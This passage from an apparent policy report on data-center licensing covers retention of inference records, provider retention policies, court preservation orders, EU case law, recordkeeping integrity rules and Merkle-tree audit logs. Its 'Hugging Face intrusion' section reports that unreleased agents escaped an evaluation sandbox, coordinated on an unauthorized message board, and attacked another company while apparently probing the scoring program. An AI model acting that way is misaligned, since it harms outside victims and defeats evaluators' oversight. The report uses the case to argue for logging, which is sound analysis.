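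Existing rules based on computing thresholds don't settle whether operators should keep inference requests or only usage metadata. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code attach duties to training but not to inference. It also points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs.

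### Who can read a request

A request normally stays encrypted until it reaches a server that holds the key. An operator that only houses a tenant's machines sees the size and timing of the traffic and the network addresses at each end, and the sender's address may belong to an intermediary. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, requests to its US and EU addresses go through a service of the network company Cloudflare, which decrypts them in the chosen region. The building's operator can't tell which OpenAI account sent a request or what the request contained.

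The model provider sees the text, but another company may store it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the cloud company handles the data when customers use Claude models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, while Anthropic handles it when they use Microsoft Foundry. A license that required "the operator" to keep inference records would therefore apply to the company that holds them in some buildings but only to a landlord in others.

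The duty to keep records should fall on whichever company decrypts the request and knows the account. The facility operator's readings of each tenant's power use and network traffic would still help expose a provider that left a large share of its requests out of its log.

### Four options

Suppose someone uses a model at the example facility in March 2027 to break into a hospital's network, sending 400 requests from three accounts. The hospital finds out in November. What investigators could learn by then depends on what the provider kept:

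| Question | Metadata for 12 months | Metadata and a hash of each request | Metadata, plus content for 30 days, or two years if flagged | Metadata and all content for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which accounts used the model during the break-in? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did one of them send a text found on a suspect's laptop? | No | Yes, if the copy is exact | Only if flagged | Yes |
| What did the user ask for, and did the model help? | No | No | Only if flagged | Yes |
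| Had other accounts tried a similar method in March? | No | No | Only if flagged | Yes |
| Who was at the keyboard? | Not for certain | Not for certain | Not for certain | Not for certain |

With metadata alone, investigators could match the times in the hospital's logs with the accounts active then, and the customer files might show that one card paid for all three. But if the accounts belonged to a security firm, investigators couldn't tell from metadata whether its staff thought they had permission to test the hospital or whether the model refused to help.

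A hash lets the provider check a text that somebody already has. If police find a saved conversation on a laptop, the provider can hash it and look for the result in its log. A match ties that exact text to an account and a time. To get a match, the software must hash the same bytes each time, including attachments and the developer's standing instructions. One extra space produces a different hash, so hashes would be little help against "best-of-N jailbreaking," which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

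Plain hashes can also reveal private information. Suppose a clinic always sends the same form, and only a nine-digit Social Security number changes. There are 10⁹ possible prompts, so a computer that tries a billion a second would find the right one within a second. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each request before hashing it, storing the salts separately, and using them only under a court order. Someone who stole only the hashes could not recover the requests this way, but the provider could no longer compare hashes to find identical requests from different accounts.

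Keeping content for a short time works well if someone notices the misuse quickly or if software flags it. In the hospital case, nobody noticed for eight months, so the content would still exist only if the screening software had flagged the requests in March. Flagging also leaves the provider with a large store of private text. If the facility handled a billion requests a day and the software flagged 0.1 percent of them, the provider would hold 730 million flagged requests after two years, many of them harmless.

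Keeping full content lets investigators search old requests for a method that nobody recognized at the time, but a thief who stole it would have a year of everyone's conversations. Even full content doesn't show what the user did with the answers or which other models the user consulted.

Storing full requests is cheap enough that cost doesn't decide between the options. If each request has 200 bytes of metadata and 8,000 bytes of text, a billion requests a day produce 73 terabytes of metadata and 2,920 terabytes of text a year. At the storage price assumed earlier, the metadata costs about $22,000 a year to store and the text about $876,000. AI agents may resend a long history with each step of a task, which could multiply the text cost dozens of times. That would still be small beside the roughly $1.75 billion a year that the site's accelerators could earn at $2 an hour each.

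### What providers keep now

OpenAI and Anthropic already use versions of most of these options for developers who connect software to their models:

| Service | Ordinary requests | Flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Not kept | Not kept, apart from suspected child abuse images, unless OpenAI has told the customer otherwise |
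| Anthropic, default for most models | Not kept | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, most capable models | At least 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, zero retention | Not kept | Up to 2 years |

A zero-retention contract covers only customer content. OpenAI's guide classifies account details, usage statistics and billing information as "system data," separate from that content, so OpenAI keeps roughly only metadata for customers with these contracts. When Anthropic's software flags a chat in its commercial products as a violation, the company may keep the software's scores for up to seven years, according to its privacy pages. Anthropic also stores transcripts of certain work sessions for six years by default for companies that want long records for their own compliance teams.

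Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly in 2026 over retaining requests to their newest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to its 30-day retention rule, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. OpenAI responded in August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, which previewed Private Safety Processing. Under this system, the customer either keeps the text of its requests on its own systems or holds the encryption keys. Automated software looks for patterns across the stored requests, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

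Two weeks later Anthropic moved in the same direction, and the two companies' policies are now closer than their announcements suggest. Under Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, business customers can store the monitored text in their own cloud accounts, and some may use zero retention until that system is ready. OpenAI now reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. It may then store their text in encrypted form and exclude it from human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI staff may read flagged text when necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

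### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident with no outside customer shows the case for keeping content most clearly. In July 2026, two unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

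METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its own findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

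Investigators of such an intrusion generally need network and access logs from both companies, which can establish which machines connected, in what order, and which evaluation they belonged to. To explain why the intrusion happened, they also need what the agents wrote, including their messages to each other and their reasoning.

Metadata alone might have shown hundreds of agents active at once and traffic leaving an environment that should have had none. It probably would not have shown the agents' motive, because an agent studying the scoring program and an agent looking for answers could contact the same servers. It also could not show whether an agent that stayed out of the attack had refused to join or had never seen the plan. Those answers matter for preventing a repeat, because a developer would fix a leaky test environment differently from a model that attacks other companies to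 improve its score.

The privacy objections are also weakest for a developer's internal agent runs, because the developer is running its own models for its own purposes. A license should require the developer to keep the full content of these runs for at least 12 months, with tighter limits on access to any personal data the agents pick up.

### The New York Times suit

Stored conversations can end up serving a purpose that the customers who wrote them never expected, as a copyright suit against OpenAI shows. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, at the request of The New York Times and other publishers, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted." The order overrode OpenAI's usual deletion of chats after 30 days. It did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had no text of theirs to preserve.

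OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), but it still had to preserve what it had already set aside. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that this is user data from April to September 2025, and that it no longer has to hold conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

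Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, recounts that the publishers first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, or 0.5 percent of its logs. OpenAI later proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Judge Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. The judges considered the other conversations relevant too, because those could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work.

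Judge Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs protected them enough. He also stressed that users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, unlike people whose phones had been tapped. OpenAI had objected that each log was a whole conversation, and *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance* reports that the company compared this to overhearing an entire private discussion instead of five seconds of one.

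That objection has some merit, since people identify themselves in what they write. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and New York Times reporters soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia. The court's restrictions on access make a similar exposure much less likely, but they work only if every recipient follows them.

In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked for sanctions in July, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations. OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

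A license that required providers to keep 12 months of content would create a much larger store for future plaintiffs to request. Constitutional limits on searches by US officials wouldn't stop a private party from seeking it. The statute would have to bar other uses of the records explicitly, and even then a provider might keep a second copy, not covered by the bar, for its own purposes.

### Would EU law allow a general duty?

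EU courts have spent more than a decade on a similar question about telephone and internet records. A 2006 directive made communications companies keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of the communications, for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), largely because it covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to serious crime. The court applied the same reasoning to national laws in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016).

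The court has since allowed exceptions. Under *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a state facing a serious and present or foreseeable threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or independent body. To fight serious crime, a state may require retention targeted at particular groups or places, or general retention of internet addresses for a limited period. It may also order companies to freeze data they already hold. A 2024 ruling allowed retention of internet addresses even for ordinary offenses, if companies store them in a way that prevents anyone from drawing precise conclusions about people's private lives.

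Shortening the retention period doesn't make a general retention duty lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022) the court rejected a German law that required providers to keep traffic data for only ten weeks and location data for four. The 12 months proposed for inference metadata is far longer.

A model provider could respond to these cases by arguing that a list of request times and volumes, without contacts or locations, reveals less about a person than telephone records do. The EU AI Act also requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which suggests that EU lawmakers think some logging duties are compatible with privacy. The court has not ruled on either point. A weaker argument is that the cases mostly concern companies that carry messages between people, while a chatbot answers its user directly. That distinction probably isn't enough, because the 2020 ruling also applied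 the EU's general data protection law to hosting services and rejected a blanket duty for them.

Compared with a duty to keep metadata, a duty to keep everyone's content seems to have almost no chance of surviving a challenge under EU law. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice found that the Data Retention Directive had not destroyed the essence of the right to privacy, partly because it did not cover the content of communications. A year later, in *Schrems*, the court held that giving authorities general access to that content does compromise the essence of the right.

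An EU member state could therefore safely require providers to keep customer files and, for a limited period, login addresses. It could also require them to preserve a named account's data on an official order. A 12-month metadata duty covering every user would be at serious risk of being struck down. A duty limited to the most capable models might be more likely to survive, but the court has approved targeting by person and place, not by how dangerous a product is. The rulings do not bind the United States, and they limit what governments may order. Anthropic's 30-day rule is company policy, so it has to satisfy data protection law in a different way.

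### The argument and a possible compromise

Supporters of keeping content argue that serious misuse may involve many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic argues that software has to compare requests over time and across accounts to find espionage, extortion or the use of a stolen password, and that it can't do this if the provider discards each request immediately. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research similarly says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behavior over time without storing some information. Content can also clear innocent users, such as a security tester whose metadata looks exactly like an attacker's.

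Opponents reply that nearly all the people whose words a provider stores have done nothing wrong, and that no promise about how the data will be used protects them as well as never having it. The New York Times case supports this argument. Many customers also have their own legal duties. Regulated companies told Anthropic that only their own cleared staff may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. A determined attacker can also download an open model and run it on private hardware, where no provider keeps records. This last objection weakens as the gap between open models and the best closed ones widens, and it is more an argument against relying on logs alone than against keeping them.

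Both companies have moved toward customer-held storage as a compromise. It would suit banks and hospitals, but a dishonest customer could exploit it. Under Anthropic's plan, warnings go directly to the customer without Anthropic's staff needing to review them, so a customer planning an attack could be the first to learn that its activity had been flagged, and could then delete the text. Gogia says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it, which works only if the customer wants an investigation.

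Salted hashes of the requests would allow a partial compromise. The provider would keep the metadata, hashes and warnings for 12 months, and the customer would keep the text for 30 days, or two years if it was flagged. A regulator could order the customer to freeze and produce the text for a named period, and the provider's hashes would reveal any altered or missing requests. Supporters of retention would have to accept that the provider keeps no copy of the text, and opponents would have to accept automated scanning and a duty to hand over text under a specific order.

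Only customers with verified owners and something to lose should get this arrangement, because a criminal with a week-old account would willingly pay a fine for deleting the evidence. For everyone else who uses the most capable models, the provider should keep the text for the same periods, and its staff should read only what the software flags or an official order covers.

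## Writing the integrity rule: naming a technology or stating a result

Retention periods and lists of required fields don't stop an operator from changing its records, so a license also needs an integrity rule. A prescriptive rule names the method, such as a type of storage. A results rule states what the operator must be able to do, such as produce any record in its original form, and lets the operator choose how. US regulators have tried both kinds in rules for stockbrokers, futures traders, drug makers and truck drivers.

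### Write-once storage for brokers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs brokers' records through Rule 17a-4, and for decades it approved storage media one at a time. According to FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, the SEC allowed microfilm in 1970, and its staff accepted microfiche in 1979 and optical disks in 1993. In 1997 the SEC changed the rule to allow other electronic storage, but only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known in the industry as WORM ("write once, read many"). Optical disks qualified because a laser burns the data into a metallic film. KMWorld pointed out that the WORM requirement still effectively limited brokers to optical storage.

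GAO reported that the industry at first expected the rule to save as much as $158.75 million if 500 firms adopted optical storage, or about $317,500 each. GAO also reported that the SEC had done no cost-benefit analysis.

The rule became outdated, and the SEC had to explain in 2003 that a combination of hardware and software could satisfy it, and in 2019 that software alone could. By then brokers worked from constantly updated databases and copied their records into a separate WORM system just to comply. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) puts the cost of a WORM system for a large broker at $10 million, plus $1.2 million a year. Those figures come from trade associations that wanted to abolish the requirement, so they may be high.

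SEC examiners rarely asked for the WORM copies, because the brokers' working systems were easier to search, but they did ask when they suspected that someone had altered a record. The copies can be worth keeping for those cases, although critics cited their rare use as evidence that WORM was useless.

A better criticism came from the Securities Industry Association, which told Computerworld that WORM doesn't prevent a broker from changing a document before archiving it.

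### The audit-trail alternative

Five trade associations petitioned the SEC in 2017 to replace WORM with general principles. In October 2022 the SEC kept WORM but added an alternative, which brokers could use from 2023. A broker may now keep records in its ordinary business system if the system keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it. The broker must be able to recreate the original record from the trail. If a clerk changes an order from 500 shares to 50, for example, the system must keep the 500, the time of the change and the clerk's identifier. An inspector can test this by picking a changed record and asking for the original.

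The SEC estimated that an audit-trail system would cost a large broker $1 million to build and $120,000 a year to run, both a tenth of the WORM figures. It expected most firms' existing systems to be enough.

Most commenters welcomed the alternative. The Financial Services Institute, a trade group, objected that it still dictated technology and would hold back innovation. The SEC replied that the alternative requires a "specific and testable outcome" and leaves the design to the broker. By contrast, a duty to have "appropriate systems and controls" might add nothing to a broker's existing duty to preserve its records. The SEC seems to have the stronger argument, since an inspector can't easily show that a control was inappropriate until it has failed.

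Another dispute was about when a record becomes final. SIFMA, Wall Street's main trade association, warned that some systems can't reproduce every version of a record. The SEC answered that the audit trail covers only the records its rules require. A broker must keep a daily list of trades, for instance, so it doesn't need a trail for each update to the list during the day.

Copying that answer into a data center license would leave a large gap. If the required record of a 90-day training job became final only when the job ended, staff could alter the running figures for three months without leaving a trail. The license should require the operator to finalize an entry for each job every day.

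The SEC also changed its rule on outside access, which had required brokers to have a third party that could download their records if they failed to produce them. The SEC proposed giving this task to a senior officer of the broker instead, partly because outside access creates a security risk. Two companies that provide recordkeeping services objected, and one argued that brokers cooperate more readily when a regulator has another way to get the records. The companies had an obvious commercial interest, but the argument is sound. The SEC eventually allowed either arrangement.

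### The futures regulator's general standard

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and many swaps, had already made the change the industry wanted. Its Rule 1.31 used to require WORM storage and an outside technical consultant. The CFTC (2017) dropped both and now requires firms to keep records in a way that "ensures the authenticity and reliability" of those records. Firms must also keep an up-to-date inventory of the systems that hold their records and produce electronic records promptly in whatever reasonable form CFTC staff request.

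A rule this general shouldn't need rewriting for each new storage medium, but a firm can't be sure it complies. When the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which settles most US securities trades, asked the CFTC to confirm that its storage method was acceptable, the agency declined to endorse any technology. It also decided against publishing technical guidelines. WilmerHale's *CFTC Rewrites Recordkeeping Requirements* (2017) notes that the change puts more responsibility on firms, and warns those regulated by both the CFTC and the SEC that the SEC's rules may differ.

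The CFTC says that firms must still maintain a "comprehensive audit trail," but the text of the rule is weaker. It covers data that a system has "produced and stored" on how and when someone created or changed a record. A firm whose software never produced such data could argue that it has nothing to keep. The proposed definition also included data on who made a change, where relevant, but the final one does not. An inspector can ask for a record and its history but has no fixed standard for judging whether the history is complete.

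Nobody seems to know how much the change saved. The CFTC asked for data on costs and benefits, but none of the sixteen comment letters included any.

### Drug laboratories

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required audit trails in 1997, the same year the SEC required WORM storage. Its regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, covers electronic records and signatures at drug makers and other companies it regulates. The software must record the time of every entry, change and deletion, and a change must not hide the earlier data. An electronic signature must belong to one person and show why that person signed, such as to approve or review the record.

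FDA inspectors can test this at a laboratory computer by comparing the raw test data with the reported results, reading the audit trail for repeated or deleted tests, and checking who has administrator rights. Part 11 has lasted longer than WORM, but companies complained that broad readings of it were expensive and discouraged new technology. In 2003 the FDA narrowed its interpretation and said it would not normally enforce some of the requirements, including the one for audit trails. Companies still had to meet the record requirements in the FDA's other regulations.

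Falsification continued even with audit trails. In 2005 Able Laboratories, a New Jersey maker of generic drugs, recalled all its products after the FDA found that chemists had replaced failing test results with passing ones. The laboratory software had an audit trail, but the company's quality staff had not been reviewing it. Later FDA guidance recommended that companies review audit trails along with the records, and that they not give administrator rights to the people responsible for the records' content.

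### Truck drivers' logs

The rule for truckers is much more prescriptive. Since December 2017, most US drivers who must log their hours have had to use an electronic logging device connected to the engine. The device automatically records driving time when the truck moves and keeps the original entry when someone edits the log. During a roadside inspection, the driver sends the file to an officer, whose software checks it for violations. The officer can also compare the file with fuel receipts and toll records.

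The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration estimated that its rule would cost about $1.8 billion a year and save more than that in paperwork. According to the agency, the share of driver inspections with an hours violation fell from about 1.3 percent in May 2017 to 0.6 percent a year later.

That is good evidence that the devices made ordinary cheating harder, but inspection data include only the violations that officers detect. Drivers can still log hours under a second driver's name or record work as personal use of the truck. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found in 2021 that compliance with the hours limits had improved, especially at small companies, but crashes had not fallen and speeding had increased. Drivers who could no longer hide extra hours apparently tried to cover the same distance in less time.

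The weakest part of the rule is certification. Manufacturers certify their own devices, and the agency removes faulty ones from its list later. Some vendors have reportedly edited logs for customers from their own servers without leaving a trace. Trucking companies also had to replace devices that depended on 3G when phone companies shut down those networks in 2022. A data center regulator should have an independent laboratory test a logging system before anyone relies on it.

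### Who controls the audit trail

An audit trail is weak evidence if the company that owns the records also controls the trail. An administrator with full rights can rewrite the trail along with the record, just as they can rewrite access logs. An inspector who asked for the original would then get a false figure and a matching trail.

A company can falsify records on a far larger scale. Bernard Madoff's staff gave SEC examiners fake trading records, including imitations of reports from the securities depository. The SEC's inspector general concluded in 2009 that examiners could have uncovered the fraud by getting data from the depository itself.

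WORM (write once, read many) storage is somewhat better, because an administrator can't edit a finished disk. But the company can destroy the disk and burn another with false dates. Some cloud companies sell write-once storage that even the customer's top administrator can't erase early, which takes control away from the record's owner. A data center operator would have to rent this storage from another company to get the same protection.

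A cheaper protection is to give the regulator a hash of the records every hour, as in the append-only logs described at the start. Neither the SEC's rule nor the CFTC's requires this. Sending hashes would also avoid much of the security risk that worried the SEC, because someone holding only a hash of the whole log can't read the records. The operator would still need a protected second copy to restore lost records.

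### Two draft rules and three missing days

A prescriptive rule for a licensed facility might read:

> Every midnight, the operator shall copy that day's job records to storage that prevents anyone from changing or erasing them for ten years after the job ends. It shall keep a second copy in the same kind of storage at another site.

A results rule might read:

> For ten years after a job ends, the operator shall be able to produce each of the job's records in its original form, along with every later change, when it was made and who made it. No employee acting alone shall be able to prevent this. The operator shall report any missing record to the regulator within 24 hours.

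Suppose an administrator deletes three days of entries for the 50-day training job described earlier, which used 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. Three days are 259,200 seconds, so the deletion removes

60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 259,200 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That leaves 9.7 × 10²⁵, just under the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. The outcome depends on how the administrator does it:

| What the administrator does | Prescriptive rule | Results rule | Either rule, with hourly hashes sent to the regulator |
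|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the entries from the working database | The copies survive, but nobody has to compare them with the database | The operator must restore the entries and report any it can't | The database no longer matches the hashes |
| Stops the midnight copying or the audit trail for three days, then deletes the entries | The storage never receives the entries | The operator must report the loss but may be unable to restore the entries | The hashes reveal the deletion, or stop arriving |
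| Deletes both the entries and their audit trail | The copies survive | The operator has broken the rule if it can't restore the entries | The database no longer matches the hashes |
| Deletes the entries on management's orders | Management can destroy the storage and blame a fault | Management can simply not report the loss | The operator has to explain the mismatch |

The prescriptive rule is better at preserving log entries, while the results rule makes it more likely that someone will notice if they are lost. The regulator could penalize a loss under the results rule but still wouldn't know how much computing the job had used. Without the hashes, neither draft works against dishonest management. Even with them, management could destroy every copy of the entries, so the license should treat an unexplained mismatch as a serious violation by itself.

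Cost is not a strong reason to choose one over the other. By the SEC's figures for a large broker, ten years of WORM storage would cost $22 million and ten years of an audit trail would cost $2.2 million. Both amounts are tiny compared with the example facility's potential rental income.

### What to prescribe and what to leave open

The license should prescribe whatever the regulator or another operator must rely on. That includes when an entry closes, how often the operator sends a hash, who receives it, and the deadline for reporting a loss. It also includes the separation of duties suggested earlier for access logs, which should extend to the protected copy.

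The file format belongs on the same list. The SEC requires brokers to be able to produce records both in a form people can read and in one software can search. It explains that a printout or PDF of a huge spreadsheet can delay an examination. A PDF listing 60,000 serial numbers could cause the same delay. If every operator chose its own format, the regulator would also struggle to add up one developer's jobs across several sites.

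The rule can let the operator choose its storage, database software and backup design, provided it can pass a test. An inspector could have the operator create a dummy job, ask an administrator to delete its record, and see whether the system raises an alarm and staff can recover the record. The operator should pass this test before the site opens, and again at each inspection without knowing the date in advance.

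The hash function is a special case because everyone must use the same one and it will eventually become unsafe. SHA-1, once a US government standard, failed in 2017 when researchers produced two different files with the same hash. A license should therefore name the function in a technical annex that the regulator can update in months.

The number of licensees also affects the choice. The SEC oversees about 3,500 brokers, nearly half of them with assets under $1 million, and can't review each one's storage design. Naming a method saves small firms from devising their own. A regulator with perhaps a few dozen licensed facilities could review every design and tell the operator in writing whether it complies, which is the assurance the CFTC refused to give.

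## Building an append-only log that an outsider can check

A regulator with only an hourly hash of the records could detect a change but do little else. It would need the whole file, including every other customer's jobs, to check one job against the hash. It would also need the previous hour's file to check that the operator had only added new entries. An append-only log arranges the hashes so that a few of them are enough for either check.

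### A chain of hashes

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide. For digital files they proposed a service that issues numbered certificates. Each contains the time, the hash of a client's document and a hash that depends on the certificates before it. A simplified version for an operator's log is

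linkₙ = hash(entryₙ, linkₙ₋₁).

If someone changes entry 500, link 500 changes, and so does every later link. Anyone who holds a later link can therefore detect the change.

The owner of the chain can still rewrite all of it. A computer that makes a million hashes a second could rebuild a chain of a billion entries in about 17 minutes, and the new chain would be consistent. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that a long enough fake chain was the only attack left. As a defense, they had clients keep their certificates, so a suspicious person could call the next client in line and compare.

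The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's time-stamping ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has 2018 photographs of Surety's then-current hash printed in the New York Times. To rewrite its chain unnoticed, Surety would have to replace the newspapers in every library.

Chains are also slow to check. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one randomly chosen entry belongs to a log of 80 million entries. Their tree-based design needed 3 kilobytes.

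### A tree of hashes

A Merkle tree hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. With eight entries it looks like this:

```
                  R
            /           \
        M                   N
      /   \               /   \
    I       J           K       L
   / \     / \         / \     / \
  A   B   C   D       E   F   G   H
  |   |   |   |       |   |   |   |
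  1   2   3   4       5   6   7   8
```

A is the hash of entry 1, I is the hash of A and B together, and the root, R, depends on all eight entries.

Suppose an inspector has R from a checkpoint and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The operator hands over entry 3 and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hashes D, I and N. The inspector then makes four calculations:

1. Hash entry 3 to get C.
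2. Hash C and D to get J.
3. Hash I and J to get M.
4. Hash M and N to get R.

If the result matches the checkpoint, entry 3 is in the log at the third position. If someone had changed the entry, C would be different and the result would not be R. For the other seven entries, the inspector sees only hashes.

A *consistency proof* shows whether the log's earlier entries have stayed the same as it has grown. Suppose the inspector also has a checkpoint from when the log had six entries. Its root was the hash of M and K. The operator now supplies K, L and M. The inspector hashes M and K to get the old root, hashes K and L to get N, and hashes M and N to get R. If both roots match, the first six entries are unchanged and the operator has only added two. If someone had altered entry 2 after the old checkpoint, M would have changed, and no single value of M could produce both roots.

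These rules come from *RFC 9162*, an experimental internet specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, which includes an example tree with seven entries. The specification also adds one byte before each entry and a different byte before each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. For a billion entries, log₂(10⁹) ≈ 29.9, so the proof contains at most 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof contains at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

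### Checkpoints and witnesses

The operator signs each checkpoint, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. The proofs can reveal tampering only when checked against checkpoints that outsiders hold. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the owner of a log knows nobody will check an entry, the owner can change it undetected.

Checking also fails if the operator shows different logs to the regulator and the customer's auditor. Laurie and colleagues admit that their protocol doesn't prevent this and that users therefore have to trust the log's operator.

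Witnesses solve the problem by storing the last checkpoint they signed for each log. When the operator sends a new checkpoint, the witness requests a consistency proof between the two and countersigns only if the proof is valid. An honest witness that has signed a checkpoint covering the 90-day job can't later sign one from a log that omits the job.

The license has to specify how many signatures a checkpoint needs. If there are *n* witnesses and each checkpoint needs *k* signatures, two contradictory checkpoints can both be valid only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses sign both. With five witnesses, the operator has to corrupt only one if a checkpoint needs three signatures, but three if it needs four. Requiring all five would be stricter, but one witness's broken server would then delay every checkpoint, so four out of five seems reasonable.

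The regulator should be one of the witnesses, and the others could be universities, auditors or rival operators. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) proposed linking the histories of services that don't trust each other. Data center operators could do this by recording each other's checkpoints in their own logs. But rivals might share an interest in weak enforcement, so they shouldn't make up most of the witnesses.

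Witnesses also limit the damage from a stolen signing key. A thief could use the key to sign a false history but couldn't produce a consistency proof linking it to the checkpoint each witness already holds.

### Twelve years of Certificate Transparency

Web browsers have relied on logs of this kind for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the server belongs to the bank. Any authority can vouch for any site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, forged a certificate for Google's sites and used it against Gmail users in Iran. A team at Google responded in 2013 with Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. Cloudflare, which runs some of the logs, puts the total at more than 17 billion certificates. One Cloudflare log, Nimbus2024, holds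 962 million, close to the billion entries in the calculation above.

Outsiders have used the logs to catch real errors. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that in September 2015 Google found an unauthorized preliminary certificate for google.com, issued by an authority that Symantec owned. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the site owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work," which showed that Symantec's account was incomplete.

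A log helps only if someone checks it properly. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address Cloudflare uses for a public service. Cloudflare runs a monitor, a program that continually downloads the logs and checks them, but its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) acknowledges that the company learned of the certificates from outsiders. Volume makes monitoring harder. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* explains that every routine renewal used to trigger an alert, which made a suspicious certificate easy to miss. A regulator's software would similarly have to pick out a few odd entries among millions of ordinary ones.

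Logs themselves also fail. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log:

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log accepted an entry but never added it | 6 | 6 |
| Entries went in after the promised deadline | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 4 | 4 |
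| Lost data, an inconsistent entry or a compromised private key | 3 | 3 |

Ayer attributes only one of the 23 to a security breach. Most were honest mistakes, though some of these looked like fraud. In 2016, for example, one operator reused its log's key for a test log and produced contradictory checkpoints. A regulator that receives two contradictory checkpoints should investigate at once, but shouldn't assume that the operator meant to deceive.

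Browsers retired a log called Yeti 2022 because one bit in it was wrong. In June 2021 Ayer's monitor calculated a root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries that didn't match the operator's checkpoint. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how he traced the mismatch to one entry, then flipped each bit of its correct hash in turn until one result fitted the tree. The bit had changed before the operator signed the checkpoint, probably because of faulty hardware or a cosmic ray. The operator couldn't repair the log without finding a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which is practically impossible. Websites kept working because each certificate has to be in several logs.

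A data center regulator shouldn't discard a whole log because of one flipped bit, since the proofs for all the other entries still work. The operator could report the damaged entry and keep using the log. An inspector could repeat Ayer's test to check whether a single flipped bit was a plausible explanation, because a deliberate edit to a record would change about half the bits of its hash.

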